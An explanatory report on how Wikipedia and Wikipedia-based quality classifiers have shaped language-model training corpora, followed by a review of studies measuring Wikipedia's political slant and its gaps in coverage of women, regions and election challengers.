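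Experiments suggest that mixing Wikipedia and other curated sources into pretraining data can lower a model's performance if the web text is already well filtered, which is one reason to give Wikipedia less weight. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models on different corpora and compared their average scores on 22 tests of language understanding, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and forum answers raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text came from C4, an older and less selective corpus, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the team used its own carefully filtered web text.

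The experiment used small models and did not test Wikipedia separately from the other added sources. Still, it suggests that established sources are most useful when the web text used alongside them is poor. As developers got better at filtering web pages, they had less reason to rely on Wikipedia.

### How does a quality classifier work?

Most of a typical corpus is web text, so a rule for choosing web pages can affect a model more than the weight of any single small source. GPT-3's filter is a well-documented example of such a rule. OpenAI built and used it in five steps:

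1. Developers collected positive examples, which were Wikipedia articles, books and WebText, a set of pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for.
2. They took unfiltered pages from Common Crawl as negative examples. No one had judged these pages to be bad. They were simply ordinary web pages, including some good ones.
3. Software converted each document into a list of numbers that recorded which words it contained.
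4. A training program gave each word a positive or negative weight so that the weighted sum separated the two groups as well as possible. A word such as "census" might raise a page's score, while "checkout" might lower it.
5. The finished classifier gave every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, and a selection rule used the score to decide which pages to keep.

GPT-3's selection rule was partly random. OpenAI kept a page if a random number, drawn from a distribution that mostly produces small values, was larger than 1 minus the page's score. A page with score *s* therefore had a 1 / (2 − *s*)⁹ probability of being kept. A page with a score of 1 was always kept, while one with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance, one with 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one with 0 had a 0.2% chance. A modest difference in vocabulary could make a page many times less likely to be kept.

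The classifier measures how closely a page's words resemble the positive examples, not whether its claims are true, so the choice of examples largely determines what "quality" means.

### Three ways to use Wikipedia as a standard

Developers have built Wikipedia into web filters in at least three ways, and these carry different parts of its rules.

The simplest way to build a quality filter from Wikipedia is to use its articles as positive examples. Google used them for GLaM, along with books and a few selected websites. Such a filter favors text with an encyclopedic tone, but it contains no direct information about which newspapers Wikipedia's editors trust.

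Another method is to measure how predictable a page is to a model trained on Wikipedia. In its summary of LLaMA's data, *Dolma* (2024) explains that CCNet, a set of tools for processing Common Crawl, works this way. CCNet uses an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, and calculates the page's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicted the text. If the model gives the actual words an average probability of 1 in 50 (using the geometric mean), the perplexity is 50. Low perplexity indicates that the page's short word sequences resemble Wikipedia's. This method also favors encyclopedic style, and it needs no negative examples.

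Touvron and colleagues at Meta used CCNet for LLaMA, then trained a linear model to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages. They discarded every page that the model did not classify as a reference.

Wikipedia articles made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training mix, while web text that passed this reference filter made up 67%, about 15 times as much. The filter kept pages that resembled those cited in Wikipedia, and most of the pages it kept had probably never been cited there.

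### Do editors' verdicts on sources pass through the filter?

When developers use cited pages as positive examples, they use thousands of editors' decisions about sources as training data.

Wikipedia editors' decision about one source can affect the selection of others. Suppose editors deprecate a tabloid and remove most citations to it. When a developer later collects Wikipedia's references as positive examples, few of the tabloid's stories will be among them, but many may remain among the random pages. The classifier can then learn to give lower scores to the tabloid's typical vocabulary. It will apply the same weights to a small local paper that uses similar language, even if no editor has ever discussed that paper.

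GPT-3's positive examples depended less on Wikipedia editors' decisions than LLaMA's did. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that the *Daily Mail* was the ninth most common website in a public replica of WebText, with about 58,000 pages. English Wikipedia's editors had banned most uses of the *Mail* in 2017, but Reddit users continued to link to it. GPT-3's filter therefore probably treated many *Mail* stories as examples of good writing, while LLaMA's reference filter would have included only those Wikipedia still cited.

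The reference filter may not have reproduced editors' verdicts accurately. Wikipedia cites many pages for narrow purposes, such as a company's website for its founding date or a database for a footballer's goals, and these all count as positive examples. Many reliable pages have never been cited and can appear among the negatives. The classifier also scores each page from that page's features alone, so it may learn to recognize news reports without learning which ones are accurate.

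Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings. The two groups received similar scores, with no statistically significant difference. An unreliable outlet can evidently write in a style that such a filter scores highly.

The result suggests that a word-based classifier is better at recognizing a kind of writing than a reliable publisher. It doesn't settle the question for LLaMA, whose filter had different positive examples and might have picked up more about reliability. That reference filter probably preserved Wikipedia's preference for news and scholarship over blogs and advertising fairly well, but it may have mostly lost Wikipedia's finer judgments, such as those between two newspapers with the same style.

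### Whose writing do these filters favor?

Gururangan and colleagues also used their replica to test whose writing it rated highly. They collected 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data on their areas. School newspapers suit this test because they are a single genre written in very different places.

Newspapers from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, more urban and more educated areas, received higher scores. Each effect was modest with the others held constant. Raising the share of local adults with a college degree by 17 percentage points raised a newspaper's average score by about one percentage point, as did doubling local home values. These differences add up in places that are rich, urban and educated, but together the measured factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

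Subject and style made a larger difference. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Articles with words such as "I" and "you" scored about 5 points lower, and doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points. A filter that scores articles this way would be more likely to discard a student's account of a family meal than an essay on national politics, regardless of how well each was written.

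The researchers found a similar pattern in essays from an English-language examination. The question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score much better than the human examiners' grade did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction.

Wikipedia is not responsible for the whole pattern, because the replica also used books and popular web pages as positive examples. The schools in the study were also not a random sample, because they all used the same website template. But the results show that a filter can favor the writing of some communities without any rule about those communities.

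Later developers have found other kinds of writing that standard filters exclude. The Reflection Team applied a widely used set of filtering rules to the technical web pages it had chosen for Beam. The rules, which judge pages by features such as length and the share of ordinary words, would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each of three technical subject areas. The team therefore sorted pages by subject before filtering them.

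### What replaced Wikipedia as the standard?

*DataComp-LM* gave developers a practical reason to use other positive examples. Li, Fang and colleagues kept the classifier type and negative examples the same and changed only the positive examples. For each set of positive examples, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring 10% of pages, then gave every model the same tests.

| Positive examples | Average score on 22 tests |
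|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus popular explanations from a Reddit forum | 41.0 |
| A mix like GPT-3's, with Wikipedia, books and popular web pages | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 |
| Popular web pages alone | 34.7 |

The winning set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, with highly rated posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. A similar web corpus that used simple rules and no quality classifier scored 36.9. On this measure, selecting pages that looked like Wikipedia was slightly worse than using no classifier.

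Filtering by predictability worked better. In a separate comparison of smaller models, Li, Fang and colleagues kept pages whose text was predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This raised the score from 27.5 to 29.0, while filtering with their preferred classifier reached 30.2.

These tests mostly consist of short questions about common sense, language and general knowledge, so it's not surprising that training on text full of questions and explanations helps. The comparison didn't measure whether the new filter selects more accurate or more balanced pages on disputed subjects.

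Other developers began to use language models to judge the quality of web pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus from 2024, a large language model scored a sample of pages for their educational value. The developers then trained a small classifier to predict those scores for the rest of the web. The classifier learned from the model's scores instead of from Wikipedia articles or the pages they cite.

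The Reflection Team took this approach further for Beam. It wrote instructions for a strong language model, had the model label several hundred thousand web pages as worth keeping or not, and trained a small classifier on the labels. The team then compared this classifier with those from DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On a sample of ordinary web pages, the older classifiers reached 0.60 and 0.66, while Beam's reached 0.95.

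This comparison favors Beam's classifier because the same language model labeled its training data and supplied the correct answers for the test. In a fairer test, the team also trained models on the pages each classifier selected. On general web text, models trained on the Beam classifier's selections matched those trained on DataComp-LM's with about a quarter less computation.

### From repeating Wikipedia to repeating high-scoring pages

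Some developers also use newer classifiers to set how often a page appears in training. They sort web text by score into 20 tiers of equal size, discard the lower tiers, and repeat the higher ones more often. Olmo 3's developers introduced this approach, and the Reflection Team adopted it.

For Beam, the Reflection Team began this step with the 14.9 trillion tokens of English web text that remained after it removed duplicates and applied several simpler filters. It kept the top nine tiers, or 45% of the text. The team trained the model on the best pages about twice and on the retained pages about 1.5 times on average. In the team's experiments, this schedule needed roughly 10% less computation than using all the retained pages equally often.

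The K2 Team considered a different signal, how many years a page stays online. This signal could favor established institutions with stable websites, but it doesn't depend on a page's style or its place in an encyclopedia.

Any page with a high enough score can therefore now receive the extra training passes that GPT-3's developers gave to Wikipedia by name. A clear explanation on a personal blog can receive more passes than a dull Wikipedia article. In principle, this weakens the advantage of the sources that Wikipedia's editors prefer, though those sources may also produce many of the high-scoring pages.

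### How much of the old link survives?

Open training corpora still typically include Wikipedia's text. Olmo 3's pretraining makes less than one full pass over it, while recipes that repeat small sources make several, and mid-training can add more. Editors' decisions about what an article says can therefore reach a model directly.

Few recent published recipes still use the pages Wikipedia cites to filter training data. The filters for DataComp-LM, Olmo 3 and Beam do not use Wikipedia's references as positive examples. If editors deprecated a newspaper today, the decision would change Wikipedia's articles but would not obviously lower the scores these filters give the newspaper's own pages. Developers of closed models rarely describe their filters and may still use the references.

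Wikipedia may still influence the filtering of web pages indirectly. The language models that now label pages learned what good writing looks like partly from Wikipedia and from corpora shaped by older filters. If they give higher ratings to pages with a detached tone and mainstream sources, a new classifier trained on those ratings can learn the same pattern without any developer intending it. This is plausible, but the developers' comparisons of classifiers do not test it. Because the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers are public, an outside researcher could use them to score articles on the same events from newspapers that Wikipedia's editors rate as reliable and from those they have deprecated. The researcher could then check whether the gap in scores is larger than differences in style and length can explain.

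## Is Wikipedia politically slanted, and how can anyone tell?

Critics such as Larry Sanger say Wikipedia's articles favor the left. Researchers have tested this by counting partisan phrases, scoring the news outlets that editors cite, and rating how favorably articles mention politicians. Most of these tests have found a modest lean to the left in coverage of American politics, but they measured it against different baselines.

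### Slanted compared with what?

Wikipedia can only be called slanted relative to some baseline. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), a column in the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write for one another, calls choosing that baseline a "non-trivial problem." Johnson and colleagues say that no neutral body of knowledge exists to compare Wikipedia with, so they advise researchers to explain why they chose their comparison and what a difference from it would mean.

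How slanted a passage appears depends heavily on what it is compared with. In the invented debate about lowering the voting age to 16, the original passage leaned strongly toward one side relative to the public but not at all relative to the press. Neither comparison shows whether the passage's arguments are sound.

| Baseline | What a lean to the left would mean | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
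| Congress | Articles use Democrats' vocabulary more than Republicans' | Whether either party's vocabulary is fair |
| The public | Left-wing views get more space than their popular support would justify | Whether the public is well informed |
| Reliable sources | Editors select or summarize their sources in a way that favors the left | Whether the sources themselves lean |
| The facts | Articles contain errors or omissions that favor the left | Who decides what the facts are |

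Editors have broken Wikipedia's due weight rule if articles lean relative to reliable sources, but they may have followed it exactly if articles lean only relative to Congress or the public. None of the main studies compares articles with the full range of reliable sources or with an independent record of the facts, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about whether editors follow Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

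### Counting partisan phrases

The oldest measurements of Wikipedia's slant use an index that Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) built for American newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?*. The index relies on the two parties often using different words for the same thing. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called the federal tax on the property of people who have died the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year *The Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax," while the more conservative *Washington Times* used it 1.3 times as often.

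Gentzkow and Shapiro selected 1,000 phrases of two or three words that separated the parties well and that newspapers also used. For each phrase *p*, they fitted a straight line across the members of Congress:

*f*ₚ = *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ*y*

Here *f*ₚ is the phrase's share of all the listed phrases a member used, and *y* is the share of the 2004 vote that George W. Bush won in the member's district or state. The slope *b*ₚ is positive for phrases that members from more Republican areas prefer. To score a text, the researchers calculated the value of *y* that best fits its phrases:

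*ŷ* = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σ *b*ₚ²

Suppose the list contained only "death tax" and "estate tax." Members from districts where Bush won 30% of the vote say "death tax" 10% of the time, and members from districts where Bush won 70% say it 90% of the time. For "death tax," this gives *b* = 2 and *a* = −0.5. For "estate tax," it gives *b* = −2 and *a* = 1.5. An article that uses "death tax" once and "estate tax" three times has shares of 0.25 and 0.75, so its score is:

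[2 × (0.25 + 0.5) − 2 × (0.75 − 1.5)] / (2² + 2²) = 3 / 8 = 0.375

The article's wording resembles that of a member of Congress from a district where Bush won 37.5% of the vote. An article with neither phrase would score 0.5 under the same formula. Researchers who apply the index to Wikipedia subtract this no-phrase score (0.49 in the real index), so that zero is the midpoint and negative numbers indicate Democratic wording. Subtracting 0.5 gives the example article a score of −0.125.

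The index is noisy even for the politicians whose speeches it is based on. Their scores correlated at 0.61 with their actual ideology (*y*), which implies that about 37% of the variation in scores reflected ideology and the rest was noise. Gentzkow and Shapiro also caution that the index can compare newspapers with one another but not with a standard of unbiased reporting. For example, "estate tax" is the tax's official name, but a writer who uses it scores as a Democrat because Republicans campaigned for a different name.

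### What the phrases showed about Wikipedia

In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu applied the index to Wikipedia as it stood in January 2011. They collected every article that contained "republican" or "democrat" and removed those about other countries, which left 70,668. Of these, 28,382 (40%) contained at least one of the listed phrases, so the other 60% had no measurable slant.

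The scored articles averaged −0.09. The index is in units of vote share, so this is roughly the difference in language between a district where Bush won 49% and one where he won 40%. The standard deviation was 0.28, about three times the average lean, so an individual article's slant could differ widely from the average. Greenstein and Zhu counted more articles on the Republican side of zero (about 17,900) than on the Democratic side (about 10,500), but the average was negative because the Democratic-leaning articles tended to lean further.

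Scores also varied by subject. Articles on civil rights averaged −0.16 and those on government −0.14, while articles on trade averaged 0.06. Articles on foreign policy, war and abortion averaged close to zero.

Some of these differences probably come from what the articles are about. "Rosa Parks" and "civil rights movement" are among the most Democratic phrases on the list, and "Saddam Hussein" is among the most Republican. An article on the Montgomery bus boycott would score as Democratic however its editors wrote it. Gentzkow and Shapiro ran into this problem with the *Chicago Defender*, a historically Black newspaper, which scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it used the phrase "African American" so often. They dropped it from their analysis.

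Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia had moved toward the center. The average slant score was −0.53 in 2002, −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 in 2010. Most of the change came from new articles with a different slant, and editors rarely changed an existing article's slant much. Articles created in 2002 still averaged −0.29 eight years later.

### Comparing Wikipedia with Britannica

Comparing two encyclopedias' articles on the same subject avoids much of the confusion between subject and slant, because both articles about Rosa Parks, for example, have to use her name. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with Encyclopædia Britannica articles on the same subjects, using text from June 2012. They calculated each article's slant and its "bias," their term for the size of the slant regardless of direction.

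| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant (negative is Democratic) | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Average length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Listed phrases per article | 6.1 | 2.0 |

Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned slightly Democratic, and Wikipedia leaned further. The gap was large for articles on government, which averaged −0.14 in Wikipedia and −0.05 in Britannica, where negative scores indicate a Democratic slant. On immigration, Wikipedia was a little more Republican than Britannica.

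Article length accounts for much of the difference. The study counts an article with no listed phrases as perfectly neutral, which favors short articles. When Greenstein and Zhu adjusted for length, the gap in slant fell from 0.036 to 0.013, and Wikipedia's bias per word was slightly lower than Britannica's. A reader who finishes a long Wikipedia article will still see more partisan phrases, but this doesn't show that its editors choose words less carefully.

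Greenstein and Zhu also checked whether the result depended on phrases with no obvious alternative. A copy editor found that 638 of the 1,000 phrases, such as "death tax," had an alternative. The results were similar with only those phrases.

Wikipedia articles with more revisions had less bias. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a drop in bias of about 0.01, while doubling an article's length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. Greenstein and Zhu conclude that heavy revision brings Wikipedia's bias close to Britannica's, but the estimated effect is small. If length stayed constant, closing the 0.07 gap between the two would take about seven doublings, or 128 times as many revisions, and the average article in the sample already had 1,924.

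It is also unclear whether the revisions caused the difference, because the study compares different articles at one moment. Heavily revised articles tend to be on prominent subjects, which may attract better writers and sources. Johnson and colleagues cite research that supports a causal explanation, in which slanted articles attract editors with opposing views and the most biased contributors drop out. Greenstein and Zhu had earlier found that individual articles changed little over time, which suggests that this process is slow.

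Both studies describe Wikipedia as it was before its editors deprecated the *Daily Mail* or downgraded Fox News, and more than ten years before the March 2023 text in Olmo 3's corpus. The phrase list comes from the politics of 2005, so it would miss the vocabulary of most later disputes.

### Which news outlets do editors cite?

Instead of an article's wording, a researcher can examine its sources. Yang and Colavizza (2024), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, began with 29.3 million citations from English Wikipedia as of May 2020. They scored news outlets using the political leanings of each outlet's followers on Facebook, which sorted users into five groups:

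score = −2 × (very liberal) − 1 × (liberal) + 1 × (conservative) + 2 × (very conservative)

Each term in parentheses is that group's share of the outlet's audience, and moderates count as zero. If an outlet's followers were 20% very liberal, 30% liberal, 30% moderate, 15% conservative and 5% very conservative, it would score −0.45. Scores can range from −2 to 2.

The average citation scored −0.51, about halfway between moderate and liberal. The lean was similar across broad subject areas, although articles on sports cited relatively more outlets with conservative audiences. Researchers also found that editors cited liberal news outlets more than conservative ones in the biographies of American elected officials, both Democrats and Republicans.

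Yang and Colavizza could score only 4.9 million citations, or 16.6% of the total, so the study covers less than its large starting number suggests. Many of the rest were to books, journals, databases and other non-news sources, which means the study covers a larger share of news citations than of citations overall. Readers can still infer little from the scored citations about the other sources in an article.

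One defense of editors is that they cite liberal outlets more because those outlets are more accurate. Yang and Colavizza tested this with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on factual reporting. If accuracy explained the lean toward liberal outlets, the lean should shrink or disappear among outlets with the same grade.

The factual reliability of the cited outlets did not explain the leftward lean. With the other variables in the analysis at zero, citations to outlets rated "mostly factual" had an estimated political score of −0.56, with negative scores indicating a lean to the left. By comparison, citations to outlets rated "mixed" were 0.20 further left, those rated "high" were 0.09 further left, and those rated "very high" were 0.16 further right. All four groups were well to the left of zero, and scores did not move steadily in either direction as reliability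 rose. Reliability, subject and editing project together explained less than 5% of the variation in scores.

This result depends on the accuracy of the ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check gave *The Guardian*, the most cited outlet in the "very liberal" group, a "mixed" grade, which many editors would dispute. YouTube counted as a single outlet of low reliability even though it hosts videos from thousands of publishers. When Yang and Colavizza removed it, the apparent association between low reliability and conservative audiences disappeared.

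Controlling for reliability does not show that editors prefer liberal outlets. To show that, a researcher would need to know the average score of all the reliable reporting that editors could have cited. If that average were also −0.51, editors choosing reliable reports at random would produce the same lean, whereas if it were zero, the lean would have to come from their choices. Johnson and colleagues recommend separating these explanations because their remedies differ. Changing how editors choose sources would do little about a lean in the press itself.

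An outlet's audience is also an imperfect guide to what Wikipedia takes from it. An editor might cite *The New York Times* for a film's release date, and that citation counts as much as one for a disputed claim about a president. Nearly half the citations were in articles about culture. Yang and Colavizza scored whole outlets and did not examine the stories editors cited or how editors used them.

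This limits what the study implies about language models. Most training corpora remove Wikipedia's footnotes, so a political lean in the choice of sources affects a model through the articles only if it changes their text. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that editors quickly moderate negative coverage of politicians, which could keep some of a source's slant out of the text.

### Rating how articles mention politicians

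The third method measures sentiment, or how positively or negatively a text refers to someone. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, examined 1,628 political terms, most of them names of politicians, judges, journalists and organizations. Rozado took the terms from existing lists to avoid cherry-picking. For news organizations, the report used political ratings from AllSides, a company that grades media bias, according to the company's own article, *Is Wikipedia Biased?*

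Rozado collected paragraphs containing each term and gave a random sample of them to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which labeled each mention positive, neutral or negative. To check the method, Rozado also ran it on terms with obvious moral connotations. Nelson Mandela and "prosperity" came out positive, and Joseph Goebbels and "corruption" came out negative.

Articles mentioned left-of-center figures more positively than right-of-center ones, a tendency Rozado describes as mild to moderate. It appeared for American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, for news organizations, and for recent prime ministers of Western countries. Mentions of right-leaning figures were also associated with more anger and disgust, and less joy, than mentions of left-leaning figures.

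Rozado found no meaningful difference for British members of Parliament or American think tanks. If editors were generally hostile to the right, the difference should have appeared for British politicians too. He suggests that British politics may be less polarized, but adds that articles about other people with the same names could have hidden a difference.

The main difficulty with using sentiment to measure slant is that it reflects both an article's tone and the events it describes. The sentence "A jury convicted the governor of bribery" is negative about the governor, but it can be true and neutral in tone. If more governors from one party were convicted during the period studied, articles about that party's governors would have lower average sentiment even if editors treated everyone alike. But editors can also give one party's scandals more space, so it would be wrong to assume that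 conduct explains the whole difference.

Rozado answers a narrower version of this objection, that conservatives might express more negative emotion and Wikipedia simply reports it. Rozado cites research that disputes the premise and notes that GPT-3.5 was instructed to rate how the text treated the person, not what the person said. This addresses angry quotations, but not negative sentiment that comes from reporting convictions, lost elections or failed policies.

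Johnson and colleagues recommend sentiment analysis only in tightly controlled comparisons, such as between an article and the sources it cites. If *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* described a senator's career neutrally but the Wikipedia article based on them sounded hostile, differences in how senators behave could not explain the hostility.

Using a language model as the judge adds another problem. GPT-3.5 was probably trained on Wikipedia and on the same newspapers that Wikipedia's editors read. If it had learned to associate a name with scandal, it might rate a bland sentence about that person as negative. Replacing the names with placeholders before asking for a rating would test for this.

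### Do OpenAI's word associations match Wikipedia's?

Rozado also looked for the same associations in a language model. This part of the report used word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts receive similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, **u** and **v**, by their cosine similarity:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

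Rozado created embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, from the whole text of Wikipedia. He then measured how close each group of political terms was to a standard set of positive and negative words, on a scale where 1 means two lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Left-leaning terms were typically closer to the positive words, and right-leaning terms to the negative ones. This supports the sentiment result without relying on GPT-3.5's judgment, but convictions and scandals would affect both results in the same way.

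Rozado then repeated the measurement with OpenAI's embeddings. Terms with more positive associations in Wikipedia tended to have more positive ones in those embeddings too, though the correlation was mild to moderate.

Rozado argues that Wikipedia most likely influenced the models, since it came first and OpenAI has acknowledged training earlier models on it. The timing does make the reverse unlikely, but newspapers could have shaped both, because Wikipedia's editors summarize them and OpenAI's models presumably trained on many of them directly. Rozado acknowledges that a hidden common cause is possible. The correlation would be expected if Wikipedia's slant reached the models, but newspapers could also produce it even if OpenAI had left Wikipedia out of the training data.

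### Results that point elsewhere

Some studies find no particular lean to the left in Wikipedia, or find a different kind of bias. *The Wisdom of the Crowd is not a Forgone Conclusion* (Krebs, Oeberst and von der Beck, 2024) compared articles on controversial topics in several encyclopedias. Two of them openly take a point of view: Conservapedia, which a conservative activist founded in response to Wikipedia, and RationalWiki, which campaigns against pseudoscience. Their articles were less balanced than Wikipedia's and used more moral language. Wikipedia's slant was not significantly larger than Britannica's.

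This result fits reasonably well with Greenstein and Zhu's, who found a small but statistically clear gap across almost 4,000 pairs of articles. A smaller study could easily miss a gap that size. The comparison also suggests that a neutrality policy makes a difference, though sites with an open viewpoint attract different editors and also have different rules.

Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information*, ran an experiment in which they added positive and negative facts, all from reliable sources, to the biographies of serving US senators. Editors were more likely to remove the negative facts and removed them faster. The difference did not appear when the researchers repeated the test on the biographies of senators who had recently retired or died.

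The bias in this experiment favored politicians in office, regardless of party. It could come from senators' staff, loyal supporters or editors who are cautious about living people, though that caution should also have benefited the retired senators, who were still alive. A study that only compares left with right would miss this bias because it affects both parties in the same way.

In 2017, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center placed Wikipedia on the center-right, a category that otherwise included only *National Review* and RealClearPolitics. It classified websites by the politics of the Twitter users who shared their pages during the 2016 American election. This is weak evidence about the text of Wikipedia's articles, because people share articles for many reasons, including to win an argument with the other side.

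It also raises a question about Yang and Colavizza's method, which infers an outlet's politics from its Facebook audience. Their approach is more defensible, because following a newspaper on Facebook suggests a continuing interest in it, and the resulting scores agreed well with most other ways of ranking news outlets. Even so, an audience-based score should carry less weight than directly examining what the outlet publishes.

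### How large is the lean, and in which direction?

Most direct measurements of Wikipedia's text and sources find a leftward slant on American politics. Their agreement is some evidence that the slant is real, because the methods have different weaknesses. An outdated phrase list could skew a measure of wording, but it would not affect which news outlets articles cite, and using Facebook audiences to rate those outlets would not affect the sentiment of a paragraph about a governor. These results are hard to reconcile with an average slant to the right.

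The size of the slant is harder to state because the studies' scales have no common unit. The average lean in wording in 2011 was about a third of the standard deviation between articles. In 2012, adjusting for length shrank the gap in wording between Wikipedia and Britannica by almost two-thirds, though Wikipedia still leaned slightly more Democratic. The lean in sources was larger, but that scale sets zero at an audience with equal liberal and conservative weight, and the reliable press may not have such an audience. Rozado's "mild to moderate" slant falls somewhere between these results, and an unknown part of it is due to events. The average slant can fairly be called modest, but particular subjects and articles can lean much further in either direction.

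The studies provide much less evidence about other countries. Rozado's results differ between Western prime ministers and British members of Parliament, and the phrase index applies only to American parties.

They also don't show what causes the lean, which could come from editors' choices, from the press and scholarship they rely on, or from real differences between the people and parties they describe. Johnson and colleagues suggest using several measures and reading a sample of the articles measured. Their advice deserves some caution because most of them work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which has an interest in how such research turns out. But following it would make a finding of either bias or neutrality more convincing.

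## Which subjects and viewpoints do the rules leave out?

Studies of political slant measure existing articles, but Wikipedia's rules also leave some subjects without an article. Because notability depends on published coverage, people whom journalists and scholars have overlooked are likely to be missing from Wikipedia too.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women have done equally important scientific work, but journalists and historians have written at length about 40 of the men and only 20 of the women. Editors who apply the notability rule perfectly will write 60 biographies, a third of them about women. If editors instead overlook five of the women who qualify, the share falls to 27%. The sources and the rule cause the drop from half to a third, and the editors cause the further drop to 27%.

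The rules can leave out viewpoints in the same way. A community that argues mainly in meetings, sermons and private letters produces little that an editor can cite. Under the due weight rule, its views then get little or no space, however many people hold them.

### Women's biographies

For *Survival of the Notable*, Huq and Ciampaglia (2024) collected 1.98 million English Wikipedia biographies created up to November 2023, of which 19.8% were of women. Research they cite puts the share at 5% to 10% for people born in the 17th and 18th centuries.

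Editors who doubt that a subject is notable can nominate the article for deletion. Other editors then discuss it for about a week and decide whether to keep it, delete it, merge it into another article, or redirect it to one. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) examined 22,174 biographies nominated between January 2017 and February 2020. More than 25% of the nominated biographies were about women, compared with only 17% to 18% of all biographies. Editors kept about 25% of the nominated women's biographies and 17% of the men's.

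Tripodi concludes that editors wrongly doubt women's notability more often than men's. The higher keep rate did not cancel out the extra nominations, since these figures imply that women made up about 23% of the biographies editors decided not to keep.

Some of this difference could reflect the age of the articles. Women in Red, a group of editors who write missing biographies of women, had added many new ones, and new articles are often short and easy to challenge. Tripodi compared nominations with all existing biographies instead of only recent ones. Huq and Ciampaglia avoided this problem by measuring the time from an article's creation to its nomination, and still found that editors nominated women's biographies sooner. Editors also merged or redirected women's biographies into men's more often than men's into women's.

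Women's biographies may also be kept more often because their defenders are better organized. Women in Red uses a bot that alerts members when an article the group created is nominated for deletion.

Evidence of bias in final deletion decisions is mixed. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi found in *“Too Soon” to Count?* that online coverage predicted whether editors would keep pages about white male academics. Editors were more likely to delete pages about women and people of color, even when those academics had as much coverage or more. However, an earlier analysis of about 6,300 discussions, which Tripodi cites, found that editors were no more likely to delete pages about female academics. The evidence that women's biographies face more scrutiny is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more likely to be deleted.

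### Regions and election candidates

Regional gaps are harder to measure because no one has a complete list of subjects that deserve an article. One rough approach is to ask a language model for subjects and check which ones have Wikipedia articles. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) tried this with several models. Wikipedia had articles on 83% of the subjects that DeepSeek-V3 produced for the US civil rights movement, but only 70% of those it produced for Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. The comparison depends on which subjects the model produces, and some of the missing ones may not deserve an article.

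Anna Samoilenko has called Wikipedia "Eurocentric" and argues that it repeats the biases of academic history, which would make its sources largely responsible for the bias. But in a preliminary analysis, Tripodi also noticed that editors routinely discounted extensive coverage in international newspapers when they nominated articles about Gambian soccer players for deletion.

In elections, the notability rule favors politicians who already hold office. *Wired* reported in 2020 that editors did not treat challengers as automatically notable, even in US Senate races. A challenger who had never held office and was not already well known might have no article, or only a redirect to a general article about the election, while the incumbent would have a full biography. Because this affects both parties, a study comparing Democrats with Republicans could miss it, much as it would miss the protection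 of sitting senators that Kalla and Aronow found.

### How much depends on who edits?

Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, studied 80 English Wikipedia articles, half of them on controversial topics, and 20 Arabic ones. They looked up what the most active editors had disclosed about themselves. The editor publicly identified as female in 14.2% of 800 article-editor pairings. Of the pairings where the editor's location was known, 67.9% involved an editor in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan.

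The 14.2% figure is probably an undercount because many editors do not state their sex, and one prolific editor can appear in several pairings. It is still close to the Wikimedia Foundation's 2019 estimate that women made up 15% to 20% of contributors.

These gaps could come from Wikipedia's editors, who are mostly male and mostly Western, or from the sources they use. Huq and Ciampaglia cite research that found women were the subjects of between 17% and 23% of biographies in seven other large editions, including Arabic, Polish and Spanish. These editions have different editors and draw on different national presses, so the similar shares suggest a shared cause. That cause could be the historical record, but it could also be that most editors are men in all of these editions.

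The work of Women in Red is better evidence that editors matter. Huq and Ciampaglia credit the group with helping to raise women's share of English biographies from 15% to 19% after 2015, although the notability test stayed much the same. Many women had already qualified for articles that no one had written. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap editors could close.

### The same principles in other languages

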